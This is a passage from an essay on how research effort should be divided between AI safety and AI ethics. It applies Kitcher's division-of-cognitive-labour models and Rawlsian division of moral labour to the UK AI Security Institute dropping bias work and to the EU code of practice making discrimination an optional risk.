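Researchers in both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, how benchmarks mislead and how to govern AI. But the papers that engage with the other field are mostly about values and governance. None of the 59 critical bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did. The engineers who build safeguards are therefore among the people least likely to write about how their work affects the other field's concerns.

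None of this shows that the separation is harmful. Heart specialists and cancer specialists also publish separately, and few people think they should stop specializing.

### Kitcher's divided chemists

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) asks whether a scientific community might do better if some of its members worked on ideas that everyone had reason to think inferior. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for having them, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

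In his model, N chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule as quickly as possible, and each uses one of two methods. If n chemists use the first method, it succeeds with probability p₁(n), and the second succeeds with probability p₂(N − n). He calls p₁ and p₂ return functions. To keep the algebra simple, he assumes that the methods can't both succeed, so the community's chance of finding the structure is p₁(n) + p₂(N − n).

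In the simpler version of the model, each extra chemist adds less than the one before, so once many chemists are using the better method, the next one may do more good by trying the worse method. But if all the chemists choose the method with better prospects and it fails, nobody finds the structure.

Selfish chemists may do better. Suppose they care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. When a method is crowded, each chemist using it has a smaller chance of winning, so some will switch to the other. Kitcher shows that under some conditions this brings the community close to the best possible division between the methods, even though no one is aiming for it.

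Michael Strevens developed the point about rewards in 2003. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) describes two of the schemes he compared. Under "Marge", scientists earn a reward in proportion to how much they add to their project's chance of success. Under "Priority", whoever makes the discovery first gets all the credit, much as in real science. Strevens argues that Priority sends more people to the more promising project than Marge does, and that this comes closer to the best division of labor.

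### Two harms instead of one molecule

Kitcher's chemists share one goal, so once one method succeeds, the other is no longer needed. AI harms are different, because making welfare decisions fair does nothing to keep an advanced system under control. Kitcher ends by noting that one could also ask how to divide scientists between whole fields, but he does not work out an answer. The adaptation below uses invented numbers for illustration.

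Let v₁ and v₂ be how much it matters to prevent each harm, and let p₁ and p₂ be the share of each harm that researchers manage to prevent. Both kinds of success now count, so the best division is the one that maximizes

v₁p₁(n) + v₂p₂(N − n).

If each additional researcher prevents less harm than the last, and some people should work on each harm, the best division is the one where one more researcher would prevent as much harm on either side. If one more would prevent more harm on one side, somebody should move there from the other.

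Take 100 researchers and two harms, one three times as weighty as the other, so v₁ = 3 and v₂ = 1. For both harms let p(n) = 1 − e^(−n/40). On this curve the first 40 people prevent about 63% of the harm, and the next 40 prevent 63% of what is left. The best split follows in three steps:

1. The marginal return is (3/40)e^(−n/40) on the weightier harm and (1/40)e^(−(100−n)/40) on the other.
2. Setting these equal and taking logarithms gives ln 3 − n/40 = −(100 − n)/40.
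3. Solving for n gives n = 50 + 20 ln 3, or about 72.

| Researchers on the weightier harm | Researchers on the other | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.75 |
| 72 | 28 | 3.01 |
| 50 | 50 | 2.85 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.92 |

If the researchers arrive one at a time, the first 44 should all work on the weightier harm. By then they have done so much of the easier work on it that the 45th would achieve slightly more on the other harm. The remaining 56 should be split equally between the two harms, which gives totals of 72 and 28.

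So 28 people should work on a harm that everyone agrees is the lesser one, because they can prevent more harm there than by joining the others. This reason doesn't rely on hedging against being wrong about which harm is worse, or on making a concession to the lesser harm's victims. The gain over putting everyone on the weightier harm is about 9%. The exact split matters little, since anything from 60 to 84 people on the weightier harm gives a value of at least 2.96.

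The result depends on how unequal the harms are. With 100 researchers and these curves, everyone should work on the weightier harm once it is more than about 12 times as weighty as the other. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be a thousand times as weighty as bias would want about 276 people working on catastrophe before anyone worked on bias. But in a field of 400, even that person should want about 62 people working on bias.

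The best division of researchers also depends on the shape of the curves. Kitcher considers a case where the first few people achieve little and progress speeds up only once a critical mass has formed. Then a lone researcher's work on the second harm may be wasted, and the division that equalizes marginal returns can be the worst instead of the best. A field too small to form a critical mass on both harms may do best to put everyone on one.

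A model like this can help identify neglected concerns, meaning serious harms that get less work than they would under any reasonable distribution of effort. Suppose reasonable people disagree about which of two harms is worse, but none of them thinks either is more than three times as bad as the other. With 100 researchers and the same curves, each harm should then have between 28 and 72 people working on it. A harm with only 10 is therefore neglected, whereas one with 35 has too few only on some reasonable views.

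### Why well-meaning researchers miss the best split

If each of the 100 researchers asks which harm is worse, they all get the same answer and work on the same harm. They should instead ask what their own work would add, like the graduate choosing between two jobs. The hundredth person working on the worse harm adds about 0.006 to the total, while the first person working on the other harm adds about 0.025, or four times as much. If all 100 asked this in turn, and knew the answer, they would split 72 to 28 without anyone directing them.

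In this example, ambition doesn't help the way it helped Kitcher's chemists. Suppose everyone working on a harm gets an equal share of the credit for preventing it. If all 100 work on the weightier harm, each gets 0.0275. Anyone who left to work alone on the other harm would get 0.0247, so nobody leaves. With curves like these, Kitcher's prize-seekers divide themselves well only if there are enough of them to bring both curves close to their limits.

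Marge works better here, because it rewards people for what they add and so leads them to the same split. Priority suits discoveries that need making only once, such as the structure of a molecule. It works badly for much of AI ethics, because a team that corrects a biased algorithm in one city leaves the algorithms in other cities unchanged. Other people have to do nearly the same work there, and they will get little credit for being second.

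### What funders could do

A funder who supports work on both harms can compare the next grant on one side with the next grant on the other, which is hard for individuals. A programme officer who thinks catastrophe is the graver danger may still find that the best available grant is for audits, because a grant's value doesn't depend only on which harm is worse. Funders could also publish up-to-date lists of who is working on what, so that people choosing a project can see where they would add most.

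Kitcher points out that when one person would achieve too little by switching alone, a laboratory director can improve matters by moving the whole laboratory. A funder can do the same by paying for a team of ten instead of ten separate fellowships. Kitcher also mentions that the need to retrain can stop scientists from moving between fields. Grants could cover a year of retraining.

A funder devoted to one harm has fewer options, but it can at least find out what others are funding before it expands. If 90 of the 100 researchers already work on that harm, the funder should expect another grant to achieve less than its earlier ones did.

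It is much harder to say whether the present division is a good one. Neither bibliometric study measured funding, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list its influence as an open question. Even the paper counts depend on how papers are classified. Roytburg and Miller found about as many safety papers as ethics papers, whereas Silva's survey, which used different rules, found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers. Counting papers also can't show how much harm another paper would prevent.

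### When researchers cannot see one another

Kitcher and Strevens assume in their models that scientists know what everybody else is working on and how likely each project is to succeed with any given number of people. Muldoon and Weisberg object that real scientists know mainly what their own colleagues and friends are doing.

To test how much this matters, Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists choosing between two equally valuable projects, one of which needed more people. They placed the scientists on a surface where distance represented how easily two people communicate, and varied how far each could see. No two scientists could be more than about 24 units apart. When everyone could see everyone, the simulation matched Strevens's results. When the scientists could see no further than 12 units, most of them chose the easier project. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder one.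 Scientists who see only a few colleagues think the easier project is nearly empty, so they overestimate what they would add to it.

The same thing can happen in the example of the two harms. A newcomer who knows of fewer than 44 people working on the weightier harm will join them, however many there really are. Researchers who mostly meet their own side could make the opposite mistake and conclude that hardly anyone is working on the other harm. Individuals guessing on their own are therefore unlikely to get the balance right, though nobody can predict from this which side will end up with too many people.

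In a second test, the scientists could see everyone but disagreed about how difficult the projects were. Between 1% and 7% of them ended up on the wrong project, and nearly 12% when the projects differed more in difficulty. Muldoon and Weisberg also doubt that there is any true probability for scientists to know. Chemistry based on phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist, never had any chance of explaining how things burn, however promising it looked. People who work on AI harms disagree about the moral weights, v₁ and v₂, as well as the curves, which is a good reason not to treat a figure like 72 as a target.

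Still, Muldoon and Weisberg agree that a scientific community is often right to spread its people across projects. They object to the idea that scientists will manage this by themselves. If their objection is right, a specialist can't assume the present division is sensible just because many intelligent people arrived at it.

### Different projects and different ways of choosing them

Weisberg and Muldoon had earlier argued for a further kind of diversity. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), they picture a research topic as a landscape. Each point is an approach to the topic, and its height is how significant its results would be. "Followers" prefer approaches that others have already tried, and "mavericks" avoid them. In their simulation, 400 followers explored 17% of the significant approaches. Adding ten mavericks raised this to 28%, apparently because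 the mavericks led followers to more significant approaches.

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found an error in the code. The test for whether a nearby approach was better also accepted equally good ones, so followers on flat ground stepped back and forth between the same two points forever. With the error corrected, mavericks no longer helped followers. A group of 100 followers explored 23% of the significant approaches by themselves, and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The mixed group still did better overall, but only because of what the mavericks found.

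This leaves Kitcher's argument intact. Alexander and colleagues distinguish "epistemic coordination", in which people work on different projects, from "cognitive diversity", in which they choose their projects in different ways. Kitcher's scientists all choose in the same way and still spread out across projects. The case for having people work on both AI harms is also about coordination. Someone who says that the field also needs a mixture of cautious engineers and suspicious sociologists is making a claim about cognitive diversity, which needs other evidence.

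There may be such evidence. Alexander and colleagues dispute that this model shows cognitive diversity to be useful, but they do not deny that it can be. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributes the original results to implausible modelling choices and offers a different landscape model in which explorers and followers do help one another, with one restriction.

### Wrongdoers who improve the world

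Even if a field does better with 28 people working on the lesser harm, it doesn't follow that those 28 are acting rightly. Egan and Weatherson (2004), in *Prankster’s Ethics*, show why with the example of Sam, who throws pies at strangers for fun. In a society of moral saints, Sam would do some good because people would learn to take simple precautions that also protect them from worse attackers, much as fairly harmless hackers reveal weak security. Hurting strangers for fun is still wrong, even though Egan and Weatherson think that this society would be better with Sam in it and that we would prefer it even without knowing who would get hit.

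They call what Sam contributes "moral diversity", meaning diversity in how people behave as well as in what they believe. It includes some wrongdoing, although they accept that too much wrongdoing is bad and that murderers contribute nothing of value. To explain why the conclusion sounds paradoxical, they distinguish "It ought to be that somebody throws pies", which means that the world would be better if somebody did, from "There is somebody who ought to throw pies", the false claim that a particular person has a duty to.

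A consequentialist could reply that if Sam's pies improve the world, throwing them is right. Egan and Weatherson rely mainly on the intuition that it isn't. They add that the benefits can depend on the bad motive. For example, a guest who swears may enliven a dinner party, but swearing is tiresome when the guest does it as a service to the others.

Most specialists are not like Sam, because there is nothing wrong with auditing an algorithm or testing a model. If an activity is innocent, a field's need for more of it is a good reason to take it up. But some conduct in the AI debate resembles Sam's. A researcher who falsely accuses the other side of bad motives may provoke them into answering an objection they had ignored. That might improve the field, but the accusation would still be wrong. Similarly, a graduate who avoided audits out of contempt for benefit claimants could end up where the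 field needs them, but they would deserve no credit for it, because they would have made the same choice whatever everyone else was doing.

### Dividing people and isolating knowledge

In the two-harms example, 72 people have a reason to work on one harm and 28 have a reason to work on the other, but neither group has a reason to ignore what the other finds. The split depends on the groups knowing something about each other, because people can't tell where they would add most without knowing roughly how many work on each harm and how much is left to do.

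The formula also assumes that progress on one harm doesn't affect the other, which is often untrue. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof that making a learning system both private and robust is harder than making it either one alone. The toxic speech filters in Silva's survey are another example. A field could have the right number of people working on each harm and still lose much of the benefit if one group's safeguards kept undoing the other's.

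Compartmentalized coexistence is therefore reasonable only where the harms are largely unrelated. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that it can let divided groups form a broad coalition and present a united front to regulators. It works less well for problems that involve both kinds of harm. Of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, only six discussed whether many AI systems that are safe individually might fail together.

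The best argument for keeping researchers apart comes from simulations by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, described in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg, 2010). Groups of simulated scientists had to decide between two hypotheses, such as whether acid or bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In some groups, everyone shared results with everyone else. In others, the scientists formed a ring and each heard only from two neighbours. The rings reached the truth more often, but when the fully connected groups reached it, they were about five times as fast. It seems that too much communication can spread an early mistake to everyone.

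This is a reason for some independence among people testing the same hypothesis. Safety and ethics researchers mostly test different hypotheses, so hearing from each other is less likely to lead them all into the same error. The researchers in Zollman's rings were not isolated either, because every result could still travel around the group.

Alexander and colleagues simulated scientists who adopted every improvement a colleague discovered. When the value of each belief depended unpredictably on other beliefs, this copying made no difference to how well the scientists eventually did, and Alexander and colleagues warn that it can even do harm. When the values of related beliefs were correlated, copying led to faster progress. So ethics researchers should be careful about importing a safety method without checking that it works in its new setting, but they can only check methods they know about.

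Keeping up with another field takes time, but the two-harms example suggests that the loss would be small. If all 100 researchers spent a twentieth of their time reading the other literature, the field would lose the equivalent of five people's work, and the best achievable total would fall from 3.01 to 2.94, or by about 2%. The reading would make up for that loss if it prevented even a little duplicated or self-defeating work. It could also help researchers borrow useful methods from the other field. Roytburg and Miller suggest using interpretability tools from safety research to audit models for bias, and using public participation methods from ethics research to decide which values a model should learn.

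Not everyone needs to read the same research. Someone who designs filters for a chatbot with millions of users has a strong reason to follow research on which people such filters fail, while someone proving theorems about an idealized agent could probably leave most of that work to a colleague.

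## The UK institute that left bias to others

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced that the government institute that tests advanced AI models would not focus on bias. He told Parliament that his department was dealing with bias in other ways. If he was right, someone in charge had given the job to others, so the institute's staff had a better excuse for leaving bias alone than most researchers, who leave work to one another without anyone deciding that they should. The main argument for this kind of excuse comes from the philosopher John Rawls and his followers. Whether it applies to the institute depends partly on budgets and dates.

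### The remit of 2023

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out the plans. The first tests would cover four areas: misuse by criminals and weapon-makers, "societal impacts", the strength of models' safeguards, and loss of control. Biased outputs and systemic discrimination were two of the six topics under societal impacts. The department also thought the institute might develop ways to analyse training data for bias.

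In the launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, UK ministers promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. In an early progress report, the institute named Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, as the research director who would lead its work on societal impacts.

The institute's mission, though, was to keep sudden advances in AI from taking the country by surprise, so bias was never going to be its main focus. In a paper for its 2023 summit on AI safety, the UK government had already argued that existing international and domestic processes were the best way to deal with bias, misinformation and automation.

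### Kyle's letter

Kyle renamed the body the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and says it will "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He told her that bias and freedom of speech were "being addressed by my Department". His two examples were the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition for ways to reduce bias in AI systems, and work on AI assurance, which means checking AI systems and providing evidence that they are fit to use. He ended by raising the danger that models might cause harm without human direction, so loss of control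 remained one of the institute's concerns.

Kyle (2025) also maintained that little had changed, telling Parliament the same day in the statement *AI Security Institute* that the new name better matched "the priorities they have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, agreed that it had focused on security from the start. They were right about the emphasis, but bias was in the published remit and a research director was responsible for leading the work that included it, so Kyle did remove something.

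If the institute had done little work on bias by then, he was mostly withdrawing a promise rather than ending existing work. That still matters, because when one body announces that it will cover a problem, others have a reason to work on something else.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies how data and AI affect society, objected at once. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said it was "unclear if there’s still a plan to meaningfully address" a whole range of harms. His objection was compatible with specialization, since the government could have answered it by showing that a capable body had taken over the work.

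### What became of the Challenge

According to Innovate UK's *Fairness Innovation Challenge*, the competition opened on 16 October 2023, before the institute existed, so the government can't have designed it to cover work that the institute would later give up. DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025) says that four projects shared just over £465,000 and that the challenge ended in March 2025. That was at most five weeks after Kyle wrote to Onwurah. The Open University, which ran one of the projects, reports that 75 teams applied.

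The projects did useful work. The company Coefficient Systems tested nine language models on near-identical CVs under names that suggested different ethnic groups and sexes. Each model ranked the candidates for four jobs, 200 times per job. One model tended to favour women for a human resources post and men for a senior software engineering post. A team at King's College London used more than 10,000 patient records to examine a model that predicts cardiac arrest in hospital patients. The model did worse for patients with short medical records, including younger people and emergency admissions, until the team redesigned it.

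DSIT concluded that every project found some bias. This slightly overstates the result of the fourth project, at the Alan Turing Institute, which tested a model that classifies the sentiment of financial news. The team found inconsistent results but no significant gap between texts about the Global North and the Global South.

Coefficient's study tested general-purpose models, so it is close to what the institute might have done under its first remit. It also suggests that a useful test for bias can be inexpensive. The assurance work is harder to judge. Assurance can include tests for bias, but Kyle described it as a way of adopting AI safely across the economy and gave no budget or targets for reducing discrimination.

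The table compares the Challenge with two public bodies. The figure for the institute's planned budget comes from DSIT (2025), and the figure for the extra money comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, gave the Commission's budget in evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights for its inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026).

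| Body or programme | Funding | Role on AI bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness Innovation Challenge | Just over £465,000 in total | Its whole purpose, until March 2025 |
| AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year to 2029/30, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Not a focus since February 2025 |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | £17.1 million a year for all its work | One part of enforcing equality law |

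At its 2025/26 budget, the institute would spend the equivalent of the Challenge's entire funding in less than three days. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the Challenge was never the only public funding for responsible AI research, and testing for bioweapons risks probably costs more than testing CV-screening tools. The Challenge's end date damages Kyle's claim more than the size of its budget does.

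### Who works on AI bias in late 2026

Today, dealing with discrimination by AI is mainly the responsibility of regulators enforcing laws that are not specific to AI. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the Equality Act, the Information Commissioner's Office protects personal data, and Ofcom regulates communications. Computer Weekly counts at least 13 UK regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it. In a UK Parliament transcript, a witness defending the government's approach told the human rights committee that organizations have the same legal duties whether they use AI or any other statistical method. The law had therefore already assigned this responsibility, regardless of what happened to the Challenge.

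Stephenson's evidence casts doubt on whether the regulators can do it. Her commission's budget had not changed since 2012, apart from a small rise due in the coming year, and she called this a 35% cut over ten years. None of the three regulators who gave evidence together can approve or refuse a new AI product before its release.

They were less worried about gaps in the law. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom couldn't immediately think of an AI harm that none of them regulated, though he said chatbots and image generators were at the edge of Ofcom's powers. Stephenson thought social security was less well regulated than health care. She said the tax authority had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, they had not left permanently. Some might have flown out and returned across the Irish land border.

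The Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that no single body co-ordinates the regulation of AI, and that this leaves people who suffer harm without redress. It called for an AI Bill and a new regulator.

By then, the department Kyle had called "my Department" no longer existed. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced a wide reorganization of government that July. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, now works across the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. A successor department usually inherits the old one's work, but nine days after the committee's report, Narayan (2026) told another committee that the government was still examining how its institutions and regulations needed to respond to AI.

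### Rawls on who must pursue justice

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that the principles of justice apply to the "basic structure" of society, meaning its main political, legal and economic institutions and how they fit together. These principles do not apply directly to individuals or private associations, so someone who votes and pays their taxes does not have to ask before each purchase whether it will make the distribution of wealth fairer.

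Smith (2018), in *Navigating Our Way Between Market and State*, gives two reasons for this restriction: individuals can achieve little while large institutions keep reproducing an unjust distribution, and people would be overwhelmed if each had to fight poverty, disenfranchisement and every other injustice directly. Berkey (2012), in *Against Moderate Morality*, discusses these reasons and several others, including that institutions profoundly affect people's lives and shape what they come to want, before rejecting the restriction.

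Another reason is that choices that each look fair can add up to an unfair result. Suppose a hundred employers buy the same program for screening CVs, and it slightly marks down graduates of one college. Each employer loses a few good candidates, but none of them can see that the same people are being rejected everywhere. A body that can see the whole job market is much more likely to find and correct the pattern.

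Thomas Nagel, who developed the idea of a division of moral labour after Rawls, traced the problem to a conflict within each person. People care especially about their own lives, but they can also see that everybody's life matters equally. Institutions can take over much of the concern for everybody through taxes and public services, which leaves people freer to pursue their own lives.

Scheffler, who proposed the prerogative to favour one's own interests, reads the idea more broadly. In his 2005 symposium with Munoz-Dardé, he calls it a strategy for accommodating diverse values. It would be corrupt for a judge to give his nephew a lighter sentence, but an uncle who treated his nephew like any other child would be cold. If institutions ensure fairness between strangers, people can be loyal to their families and friends without injustice. Scheffler insists that this division does not justify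 economic self-interest. His reading suits the AI case well, because preventing discrimination and preventing catastrophe serve different values, and one organization may be bad at serving both.

Smith quotes Rawls as saying that this arrangement lets people pursue their own ends "secure in the knowledge that elsewhere in the social system" the necessary corrections are taking place. But Rawls was excusing individuals and private associations, and the institute is part of the state. Smith separates the division between individuals and institutions from the division of tasks among institutions, and notes that the first gives no specific guidance on the second. Rawls's argument therefore can't settle whether a regulator or the institute should handle bias, but it can help show when a body may rely on others to do the rest.

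### Objections from Cohen and Murphy

G.A. Cohen, the best-known critic of Rawls's restriction, began his critique with pay. Rawls's difference principle permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Suppose a surgeon earns £80,000 for 40 operations a month, and will do 50 only for £120,000. The extra operations would go to poor patients, so the higher salary seems to satisfy the principle. But if the surgeon could do 50 operations for £80,000 without hardship, the inequality is necessary only because the surgeon insists on it, and someone who really accepted the difference principle would not insist. Cohen concluded that a just society needs an egalitarian ethos in daily life as well as just laws. He accepted a version of Scheffler's prerogative, so he did not demand saintliness.

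Cohen also objected to how the basic structure is defined. If institutions count because their effects are profound, family customs and personal choices should count too, because their effects can be just as profound. Counting only coercive institutions would give a clearer boundary, but profound effects would no longer be the reason for it. The AI institute doesn't fit neatly under either definition. It is not a regulator and can't forbid a release, but its tests might affect how a model treats millions of people.

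Andrew Williams replied to Cohen that principles of justice must be public, so that people can tell whether others are complying. Tax inspectors can check a tax return, but it is very hard to check whether a surgeon has asked for more than the prerogative allows. Cohen answered that justice can require things nobody can measure exactly. During the Second World War, people in Britain expected one another to do their bit without a precise account of how much that was.

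Another reply is that, on Scheffler's reading, the division exists to make room for values besides justice, so it never protected the surgeon's hard bargaining. Munoz-Dardé (2005), in *Equality and Division*, questions whether equality is valuable in itself, which both sides may take for granted. She defends equality as a political ideal that rests on no values beyond those of personal morality. On her view, an institution could still say that fairness is another department's job, but not that fairness is a special kind of value that only other departments have to care about.

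Porter (2009), in *The division of moral labour and the basic structure restriction*, examines five defences of Rawls against Cohen that appeal to the division of moral labour, and rejects them all. Porter finds the division attractive but is not convinced that the conditions in which it makes sense hold for Rawls's conception of distributive justice. The idea could still apply to particular tasks where those conditions hold.

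Murphy (1998), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, also accepts the division of labour as a practical convenience, because institutions can secure justice while keeping the burden on individuals low. But he thinks the same basic principles govern institutions and personal conduct, so people should use whatever means work best. When institutions are failing, helping people directly may work better than campaigning for reform. If the institute's staff found that a new model was biased and no regulator was going to act, Murphy would not think the official division of responsibilities settled what they should do.

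Rawls still thought everyone had a "natural duty", which doesn't depend on any promise or agreement, to support just institutions and to "further just arrangements not yet established". Valentini, in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, applies this duty to cases where institutions fall short. If taxes on the well-off are too low, justice requires the well-off to support reform, but not to hand over the missing money on their own. Murphy would tell them to do whichever achieves more.

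Valentini's main conclusion implies that the natural duty won't make up for failing institutions. She argues that justice permits a person to do nothing if doing their fair share would be pointless because others won't do theirs. Justice also can't require anyone to do more than their share unless something like a contract or a role requires it. They may still have a demanding duty of beneficence, but the people who need help can't claim it as their right.

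She gives the example of a university that assigns its lecturers such rigid tasks that they can't cover for an absent colleague. Absences are rare, but when they happen, students miss classes and get their marks late. The staff should support more flexible contracts and a more collegial culture. The institute's role could likewise include covering gaps in work on bias. For example, it could be instructed to test new models for bias whenever no other public body is doing so.

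### When an assignment is a good excuse

Rawls's phrase "secure in the knowledge" suggests that a specialist institution must know others are doing the work it leaves out before it can rely on them. It can't know this unless a specific body has the job. Announcing that bias is someone else's problem doesn't give anyone that job, so someone with the authority to assign it must do so.

The body that receives the job must also be capable of doing it. Valentini follows Collins in holding that a state has a duty to achieve justice only if it would have a high enough chance of succeeding if it tried. The same test makes sense for an agency that receives a task from a minister. Finally, knowledge goes out of date, as budgets shrink and programmes end, so someone needs to keep looking. The argument therefore protects a specialist institution under three conditions:

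1. Someone with authority assigns the remaining work to a definite body.
2. That body has the means to do it, including money, skilled staff, legal powers and access to the systems in question.
3. Someone checks that the work is getting done and can change the arrangement if it isn't.

An institution that meets all three conditions may concentrate on its own task, even if it could also do some good elsewhere. If one condition fails, the institution does not automatically become responsible for all of the other body's work. Its natural duty is first to repair the arrangement, perhaps by warning the minister that the other body has run out of money.

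In February 2025, the institute's position only partly met the first condition. Kyle had authority over both the institute and the department, and he said publicly which of them would handle bias. But the institute originally had the more specific task of testing the most advanced models for biased outputs, and Kyle didn't say who would take over those tests.

The second condition was less fully met. The Challenge had already chosen its projects and was almost over. The regulators had legal powers, but the equality commission was short of money, and Ofcom's powers apply mainly after a company has deployed a system. Under the 2023 plans, the institute would have priority access to public computing power, and the government would seek early access to companies' models on its behalf. A regulator that took on the institute's bias testing would have needed some of that computing power and model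 access.

As for checking, Kyle promised to keep Parliament informed about the institute's work but made no such promise about the department's work on bias. Parliament eventually checked, through an inquiry by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, and found gaps. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, asked for a single regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. Such a regulator might do much to satisfy the first and third conditions, but it would still need the means to do its job.

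The people involved don't share the blame for these failures equally. A scientist who had joined the institute to test for bioweapons risks could reasonably take the minister's word in February 2025. Kyle had less excuse, because his own department ran the Challenge and could tell him when it would end. The institute's directors fall between the two. They didn't choose the new remit, but from April 2025 they could have learned with one phone call that the Challenge was over. Without giving up their specialization, they could then have told ministers about the gap, offered the equality commission their testing tools, and passed on any signs of bias that turned up in their security tests.

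The institute's best defence is that nobody else can do some of its work. DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments can test for certain national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge, whereas a small company ran the CV study. That is a good reason for the institute to prioritise security when assigning staff. But DSIT also said the institute would focus on research that others could not or did not pursue. If nobody else tests new models for bias before their release, bias testing fits that description too.

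### Communities that nobody assigned

The same argument fits badly when a safety researcher uses it with AI ethics in the role of Kyle's department. Nobody runs either community, so no one can assign fairness work to one and loss-of-control work to the other, and it is nobody's job to check that both get done. If each community assumes that the other will study safety filters that fail speakers of African American English, the result may be a duty gap, in which something ought to be done but no agent has the duty to do it.

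Researchers could instead rely on the state, which is closer to what Rawls had in mind. In a country with capable regulators for both kinds of harm, a private researcher would have a strong case for studying whatever seemed most interesting. The human rights committee's report suggests that Britain doesn't yet have such regulators, at least for bias. Regulators also depend on researchers to find many of the harms. For example, officials can't correct a hospital algorithm that underserves Black patients until someone notices the problem.

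A division of labour that nobody assigned may still produce good results, as in the example of the two harms and the hundred researchers. But then the defence of specialization has to rest on those results.

Funders come closest to having a minister's authority. Suppose a foundation adequately funds one institute to audit algorithms and another to run control tests, and reviews both every year. Each institute could then rely on the other much as a civil servant relies on a colleague, though only for the work the foundation funds. Where no such arrangement exists, under the natural duty, researchers should help create one, for instance by asking a funder to set it up. If nobody else will take part, Valentini's argument implies that a lone researcher has duties of beneficence but few duties of justice.

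## The EU code that made some risks optional

In Britain, one minister decided which public body would deal with bias. The European Union left a similar decision to a group of independent experts, who could list the risks that AI developers must assess but had no authority over the bodies that might deal with the rest. The experts included discrimination in their list in November 2024 but had removed it by March 2025. A duty gap can still arise when, as here, the experts have respectable reasons for their decision and the other bodies have good reasons to keep to their own tasks.

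The experts were writing a code of practice for the AI Act, an EU law that came into force on 1 August 2024. The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The code sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must comply some other way.

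### Discrimination from draft to draft

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks that every signatory would treat as systemic: cyber-attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination.

A month later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) folded automated AI research into loss of human oversight and kept the other five risks. It said discrimination could happen if many organizations used a model to make important decisions about people, or if developers built products on the model and its discriminatory patterns passed into them. The draft's listed considerations for choosing risks included whether a model's developer could meaningfully assess the risk, and whether existing work had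 shown that this was possible. The drafters evidently thought discrimination did well enough on both.

The third draft, from March 2025, cut the list to four risks and moved discrimination to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration". The final text, from July 2025, kept those four but strengthened the wording about the others.

| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Place of discrimination |
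|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | 6 | On the list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | 5 | On the list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | 4 | In an optional appendix |
| Final text, July 2025 | 4 | Developers must consider it, but need a full assessment only if they find it systemic |

### Why the drafters shortened the list

Their main reason came from the Act, which defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. A crude program from ten years ago could mark down women's CVs, so it is hard to call that risk specific to the most advanced models. Helping a novice to make a biological weapon fits the definition better, because weaker models can't do it.

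The drafters also thought that others were better placed to deal with the optional risks. Other firms build models into their products, and discrimination occurs only when one of those firms uses a model to make or inform a decision. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an analysis by the civil liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology, quotes the draft as saying that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The draft named data protection law, two laws on online platforms and digital markets, and the Act's rules for finished AI systems.

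A third reason was that the drafters wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks many companies already used, according to CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, an open letter from some twenty organizations and individuals.

### The objections

On 25 March 2025, news outlets reported that several politicians who had negotiated the Act had written to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology policy. They came from parties of the left, right and centre, and said they had never meant the assessment of risks to fundamental rights to be voluntary.

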